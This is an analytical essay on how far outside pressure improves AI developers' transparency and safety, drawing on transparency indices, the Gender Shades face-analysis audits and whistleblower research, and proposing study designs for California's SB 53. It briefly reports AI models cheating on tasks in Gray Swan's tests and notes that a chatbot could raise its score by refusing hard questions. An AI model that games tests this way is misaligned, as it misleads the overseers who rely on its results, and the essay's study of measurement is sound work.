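The 17-point drop in the average score after 2024 overstates the decline in disclosure. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and the researchers made many of the others stricter. They also added companies that disclose very little, such as xAI, which scored 14. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by about six points. Reports that companies wrote themselves scored roughly twice as high as those the researchers wrote, and the researchers wrote the reports for Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own for the earlier edition.

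Some companies, however, clearly became less open. In 2024 OpenAI named its computing supplier and described how it enforced its usage rules. In 2025 it no longer named the supplier and gave much less detail on enforcement, and its score fell from 49 to 35. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and its score fell from 60 to 31. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

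Disclosure is most lopsided for test results, the information closest to a failure rate. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published tests of their models' risks at release. Three showed how well their safeguards worked, and none gave outsiders the code and prompts to repeat those tests. Companies have an incentive to publish results that help sell a model and withhold those that could help someone suing them.

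Companies disclosed more about how they protect model weights. Eight of the 13 described their security measures, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so for the first time because of the index. This is direct evidence that outsiders got information from companies by asking for it, although a description of security measures is much easier to give than a failure rate.

### System cards that came late

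Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 and published its system card about three weeks later. Critics said the card was late and lacked detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul. Google said it was keeping them, and had earlier said that the first release was experimental.

That explanation is less convincing because the public, not just a small trial group, could use the model from the start, and a wrong medicine dose does the same harm whether or not the model is called experimental. In April 2025, OpenAI gave a different reason for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI published its card for Grok 4 about six weeks after releasing the model, although its draft framework had promised to share test results.

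Model cards came out more promptly later in 2025. OpenAI published one with GPT-5 in August, and Google and xAI did the same with Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 in November. The objections may have helped, since publishing a card on launch day is an easy way to avoid the same complaint. But California had passed SB 53 in September, so all three companies knew that launch-day reports would soon be compulsory. The law can't explain GPT-5's card, which came out before it passed, but OpenAI had usually published cards for its major models.

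A deadline is also easy to check and easy to meet. A company could publish a two-page card on launch day and be on time, while one that took another week to report its failures properly would be late. Critics who want cards to be both prompt and thorough would need to assess what they contain as well as when they appear.

### What a trend leaves out

Suppose ten developers each score 40 for transparency. Five then suffer a public scandal, and a year later those five average 50. The scores of the other five help show whether pressure caused the rise. If they also average 50, the cause is probably something that affected all ten, such as a new law. If they average only 43, the scandals might account for seven of the ten points.

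The ratings rarely allow this comparison, because the largest developers faced the same new laws at about the same time. The Future of Life Institute noted that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Testing has also become more routine, and business customers may ask for more documents than they used to. Any of these changes could raise scores even without pressure from critics or whistleblowers.

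Even where there are two groups to compare, they may have differed from the start. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored 11 points higher on Stanford's index than those that didn't. Wan and colleagues believe the code was too recent to have influenced the scores. The gap probably arose because more open companies were more willing to sign.

Scandals create a further problem because they both attract pressure and lower the score. xAI faced investigations in several countries over Grok's images, and its safety score fell by nearly half. The images that caused the investigations also counted against xAI in the index, so the drop doesn't show that pressure made the company less safe. Pressure can also be wrongly credited with an improvement, because a company that has had an exceptionally bad year will often do better the next year whatever its critics say.

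### Earning points without a safer model

After companies saw their first scores on Stanford's 2025 index, they corrected or added to their disclosures, and the average score for the same models rose by nearly ten points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points.

A developer whose chatbot gets 3% of medicine doses wrong might similarly gain several points by listing the risks it considered, describing its safeguards and publishing a whistleblowing policy, without reducing its error rate. It would gain no points for cutting that rate to 1% if it didn't disclose the change. In some cases a company can earn a point by saying that it doesn't have a piece of information and naming the firm that does.

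The index can also miss useful disclosures. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that none of its 100 questions covers OpenAI's figures on users in distress, which are among the most informative that any developer has published about a failure.

The AI Safety Index partly avoids this problem by including tests of the models themselves, but reviewers warned that passing them shows little more than "basic functionality". A company's overall grade also doesn't show customers which of its models to trust. Google DeepMind had the third-highest overall grade in summer 2026, but that December one of Google's models had the highest cheating rate of any in Gray Swan's tests, while other Google models did much better.

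## Studies that compare companies under pressure with others

Ratings rarely allow a before-and-after comparison between companies that came under pressure and similar ones that didn't. Two audits of face-analysis software, in 2017 and 2018, came close to such a comparison. Economists have compared companies more thoroughly in research on corporate fraud, where they have hundreds or thousands of companies to study.

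### The face-analysis audits

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, sold software that classifies faces as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the three products on photographs of members of parliament, grouped by sex and skin type. The products misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but 21–35% of darker-skinned women.

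The researchers sent their paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, with the company names left out. The *New York Times* reported on the study seven weeks later, and the published version named all three companies. Security researchers often give a software company similar notice of a flaw so that it can fix the product before the flaw becomes public.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the first audit's test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, a small private company.

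| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | The same, August 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2017 and 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2%, then 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1%, then 4.4% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9%, then 1.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% | Not measured, then 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% | Not measured, then 6.6% |

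All three named companies had released new versions by then. IBM took 66 days from receiving the paper, and the other two took about six months. Two months is a short time to collect photographs, retrain a product and release it, so IBM may already have been working on an update.

Nobody knows how Amazon's software would have scored in 2017, so the gap between its 31.4% error rate for darker-skinned women and Microsoft's 1.5% does not by itself show how much difference naming made. If Amazon's rate was 50% in 2017, it fell by about 19 percentage points without the company being named, roughly as much as Microsoft's and IBM's did, and naming would explain little of the gap. If the rate was already 31% in 2017, naming could explain nearly all of it.

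One indirect clue is that Amazon's and Kairos's overall error rates in 2018 were within the range of the named companies' overall rates in 2017. This could mean that only the named companies improved, or that Amazon and Kairos started out much worse and improved too. Kairos was also under some pressure, since it had responded publicly to the first audit.

Five companies is also a very small sample. There are ten ways to choose three companies out of five, so even if naming had no effect, there would be a one in ten chance that the three named companies were the three that improved most.

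### Improving on the test alone

The researchers did not share their photographs with the companies, but the 2018 paper contained enough information for a company to rebuild the test. A company could then train its software on similar pictures and score well on the test without improving much on other faces.

IBM built its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, whereas the rate in the retest was 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. For example, the software might classify 1,000 faces and reach that level of confidence on 700 of them. If it got 24 of the 700 wrong and 146 of the other 300, IBM could report an error rate of 3.4% and an outsider could report 17%. Both figures would be accurate, but a customer who used every answer would get the 17% error rate.

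The auditors' method had a gap too, because it left out photographs in which the software failed to detect a face. A product could therefore improve its score by missing difficult faces, much as a chatbot could by refusing hard questions. Publishing the number of undetected faces beside the error rate would reveal this.

IBM assembled a more diverse set of faces, a real improvement that also created a new problem. The photographs came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and the people who had uploaded them never agreed to that use.

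### Amazon's objection and the later withdrawals

Amazon objected that the retest had used an outdated version of its software and had measured gender classification instead of face recognition, which matches a face to a particular person. Amazon was right that these are different tasks, and a product can be good at one and bad at the other. But face recognition showed disparities too. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. As for the outdated version, outsiders can only test what is available at the time, and a later update doesn't help people whom the earlier version misjudged.

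Amazon had given a weaker answer to an earlier test by the American Civil Liberties Union, arguing that life would be worse if society outlawed technologies that some people might abuse. That is an argument against a ban, but it doesn't address how often the software is wrong.

In June 2020 IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress passed a law. These were clear changes in release practice, but they came more than two years after the first audit and during mass protests for racial equality, which better explain the timing. The audits had given critics a specific number to use, and shareholders, civil rights groups and then-Senator Kamala Harris had cited the audits in letters.

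No comparable study of chatbots or agents appears to exist as of early December 2026. Gray Swan's tracker could supply the repeated measurements, but Gray Swan names every company it tests, so there is no unnamed group for comparison.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Research on fraud has much larger samples. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news items per case to work out who first revealed the alleged fraud. Employees did so in 17% of cases, the media and industry regulators in 13% each, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%.

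The best-known whistleblower is not always the person who exposed the fraud. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing the fraud at Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. The opposite error, crediting a reporter or analyst whom an employee had secretly tipped off, is probably more common.

They attribute the employees' share to employees coming across evidence in their normal work, while an outsider has to look for it. This explanation should apply at least as strongly to AI developers.

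Financial rewards also seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15–30% of what it recovers. Such cases are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, and employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds compared with 14% elsewhere. Together with the overall 17%, these percentages imply that the sample contained only about two dozen healthcare frauds, of which employees exposed about ten. Healthcare may also differ from other industries in ways that the study's statistical controls missed.

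By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protections for employees had an effect. Their data end in 2004, two years after Congress passed the act, and the Department of Labor dismissed most of the early complaints. So the result is evidence that weak protection is ineffective, but it is less informative about what a well-enforced law could do.

### What larger rewards change

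The comparison of healthcare with other industries can't rule out that some other difference between them explains the results. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses a better comparison. Three federal appeals court rulings, issued at different times, strengthened whistleblowers' financial incentives under the False Claims Act, but only in the district courts under those appeals courts. Companies and whistleblowers could hardly have planned for the rulings, because appeals courts assign judges to cases at random.

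The study used more than 5,000 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012 to compare affected courts with others before and after each ruling. Affected courts received 6.9% more whistleblower lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, the share of cases it joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled rose by 3%. If the extra money had mainly attracted baseless claims, the share that settled should have fallen.

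This is the most convincing evidence here that a policy changed what insiders did, but it concerns reporting and can't show whether the companies committed less fraud afterwards.

Dey and colleagues also tracked as many as 1,168 whistleblowers, including many ordinary employees of the kind missing from a list of 30 famous cases. The whistleblowers reported that employers retaliated in 79% of cases and fired them in more than a third. Their estimated income was up to 8.6% (about $6,500 a year) lower than that of similar colleagues, while the expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of such losses.

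These figures probably understate what whistleblowing would cost an AI engineer. The researchers estimated each person's income from the typical income in their neighbourhood, so an engineer who forfeited $2 million in shares but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing.

Critics worry that rewards lead employees to bypass their employer. Dey and colleagues found no fall in the share of whistleblowers who had raised the matter internally before suing. But Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that accounting complaints became a smaller share of internal reports after 2010, when Congress created the SEC's reward programme. Dey and colleagues' result is stronger because their study had a comparison group. The share of accounting complaints could have fallen because employees made more complaints about other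 things.

### Whether companies behave better afterwards

In a 2022 study summarised by Chicago Booth, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee examined whether the SEC's rewards deterred accounting fraud at more than 1,800 companies between 2008 and 2014.

The federal programme covered all of these companies at once, so Berger and Lee compared companies that were already subject to similar laws with those that were not. Earlier laws in 17 states rewarded people for exposing fraud against the state. If a state's pension fund held a company's shares, defrauding shareholders also meant defrauding the state, so the company was subject to that state's law wherever it was based. Companies not already subject to such laws should have reacted more to the federal rewards, and they did. Berger and Lee estimate that the programme reduced the likelihood of fraud by 12–22%, depending on the calculation. If 5% of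 companies had been committing fraud, that would bring the share down to about 4%.

An earlier version of Lee's research, described in Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*, put the reduction at about 7%, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the method. Both versions measure fraud indirectly. The later one uses a score calculated from a company's accounts, which rises with warning signs such as unusual gaps between reported profit and cash. A company could lower its score by hiding its fraud better. The comparison companies may also still have been improving in response to the state laws, which would make the federal programme look less effective than it was.

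As Newswise reports, *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) compared 317 large companies whose employees had complained to the government between 2003 and 2010 of retaliation for whistleblowing with similar companies that had no known complaint. The accused companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively for at least two years beyond the year of the complaint.

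Wilde's explanation is that managers expected closer scrutiny. This is plausible because, as *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* reports, the agency that receives the complaints has to pass them to the SEC. But employees are most likely to complain after an unusually bad year, when some improvement was likely anyway. Comparing the accused companies with others that had been getting worse at the same rate would reduce this problem.

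The authorities' response to an accusation may also matter. Heese (2020) found that after the Justice Department joined a whistleblower's case, companies improved their internal controls and board independence and faced a lower risk of further whistleblowing. However, the department tends to join cases it expects to win, and companies with strong cases against them probably have more to fix.

### What a busy hotline means

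Stubben and Welch obtained nearly two million internal reports from a firm that runs hotlines for more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. An earlier version of the study covered more than 900 companies. It found that companies one standard deviation higher in hotline use (roughly the typical gap between a company and the average) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over the next three years, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018).

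This doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because a well-run company may both encourage reports and treat people better, and so would have had fewer lawsuits even without a hotline. In the earlier version, companies with weaker governance did use their hotlines less. The result is still a reason not to treat a high number of internal reports at an AI developer as a sign that the company is dangerous. If critics did treat it that way, developers would have one more reason to keep the number secret.

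Only 0.7% of the reports concerned accounting, while 54.9% concerned personnel matters such as harassment. An AI developer's hotline may receive a similar mix, so its total number of reports would be of very little use for measuring safety concerns unless the developer counted those separately.

Outsiders can also test a hotline without the company's help. In *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes (2018) made four inquiries about alleged misconduct to each of nearly 250 companies. At one-fifth of them he met obstacles such as a disconnected phone line or an email that bounced. Researchers could test the hotlines of OpenAI and Anthropic in the same way for very little money, provided they told the companies afterwards and didn't send investigators after an invented danger.

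### How far the results carry over to AI developers

The finding that rewards bring in more reports should also apply to AI companies when the misconduct is already an offence with a large penalty. A developer that misleads investors about its safety tests could face SEC enforcement, and one that knowingly lies about them to win a federal contract might face a False Claims Act suit. Insiders in those cases are in much the same position as the people Dey and colleagues studied. But if an engineer reports a model that is dangerous but legal, there is no penalty from which to pay her a reward.

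The findings on deterrence apply less well to AI developers. Managers in Berger and Lee's study risked large sanctions for an offence that the law defines in detail, whereas SB 53 has small penalties and relies largely on developers' own rules. Such a law will probably have an effect smaller than 12–22% on AI developers, although a law with fines as large as Europe's could have a larger effect.

Measurement is another obstacle to comparing AI developers. Listed companies publish accounts under common rules and auditors check them, so researchers can calculate the same fraud score for 1,800 companies. AI developers choose many of their own tests and danger thresholds. METR and Anthropic looked at much of the same evidence and disagreed about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed one of these thresholds. Researchers can measure wrong medicine doses or cheating on tasks far more reliably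 than the risk of a catastrophe.

There are also only about a dozen large AI developers, and they change quickly. Wilde could follow a company's accounts for two years after a complaint, but an AI developer may replace its main model several times in that period, and a lower failure rate could simply reflect a more capable model.

### A study using the dates of disclosure laws

The new disclosure laws take effect on different dates, which might allow a study like those of the appeals-court rulings. Comparing California with New York won't work, though, because the largest developers sell the same models in both states and will already have been under California's law for a year when New York's takes effect in January 2027.

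SB 53's revenue threshold is more useful. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 comes under the law's heaviest duties in 2027. Researchers could compare each company that crosses the threshold with companies that haven't crossed it yet. They should not compare it with companies already under the law, which may still be changing in response.

Growth is a problem for this design, since a company that passes $500 million also gains customers who ask for more documents. A second comparison, within each company, would help, because SB 53 covers catastrophic risks but not ordinary errors. Researchers could write ten yes-or-no questions about what a company discloses on each subject and apply them to every model release. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

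| Average number of questions answered | Catastrophic risks, before and after | Ordinary errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that crossed the threshold | 4, then 8 | 3, then 4 |
| Companies still below it | 2, then 3 | 2, then 3 |

Companies that crossed the threshold gained four answers on catastrophic risks and one on ordinary errors, a difference of three. Companies below it gained one on each, a difference of zero. The law's estimated effect is therefore three extra answers out of ten. This estimate would be too high if companies complied by moving staff from ordinary errors to catastrophic risks. Researchers should therefore also check whether disclosure of ordinary errors got worse.

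To find out whether the models also became safer, an outside tester would need to run the same private test on each company's models every few months, counting refusals as well as errors. The study should also record delays, restrictions and withdrawals. Researchers have to start measuring well before each company's duties begin, because companies often prepare early. For companies that crossed the threshold before 2026, researchers could reconstruct earlier disclosures from archived system cards, but could retest only the models that are still available.

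The sample would be small, perhaps 20 companies, and several releases by one company aren't independent cases. Researchers could guard against reading too much into chance differences by publishing their questions and method of analysis in advance.

A law's effect also differs from that of publicity. To measure the effect of publicity, a tester could repeat the face-analysis audits with chatbots and fix the audits' main weakness. It would test twelve companies, send each its own results in private, then publish the results of only six, chosen by lot. After six months it would retest all twelve and publish everything. Every company would have a first measurement and the same private warning, so a larger improvement among the six named companies would probably be due to publicity. There are 924 ways to choose six companies out of twelve, so a lucky draw is much less of a worry than with five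 companies. If a failure put people in immediate danger, the tester would have to warn the public about every affected company right away and leave that failure out of the experiment. Some unnamed companies would also react to their rivals' bad publicity, which would make naming look less effective than it is.
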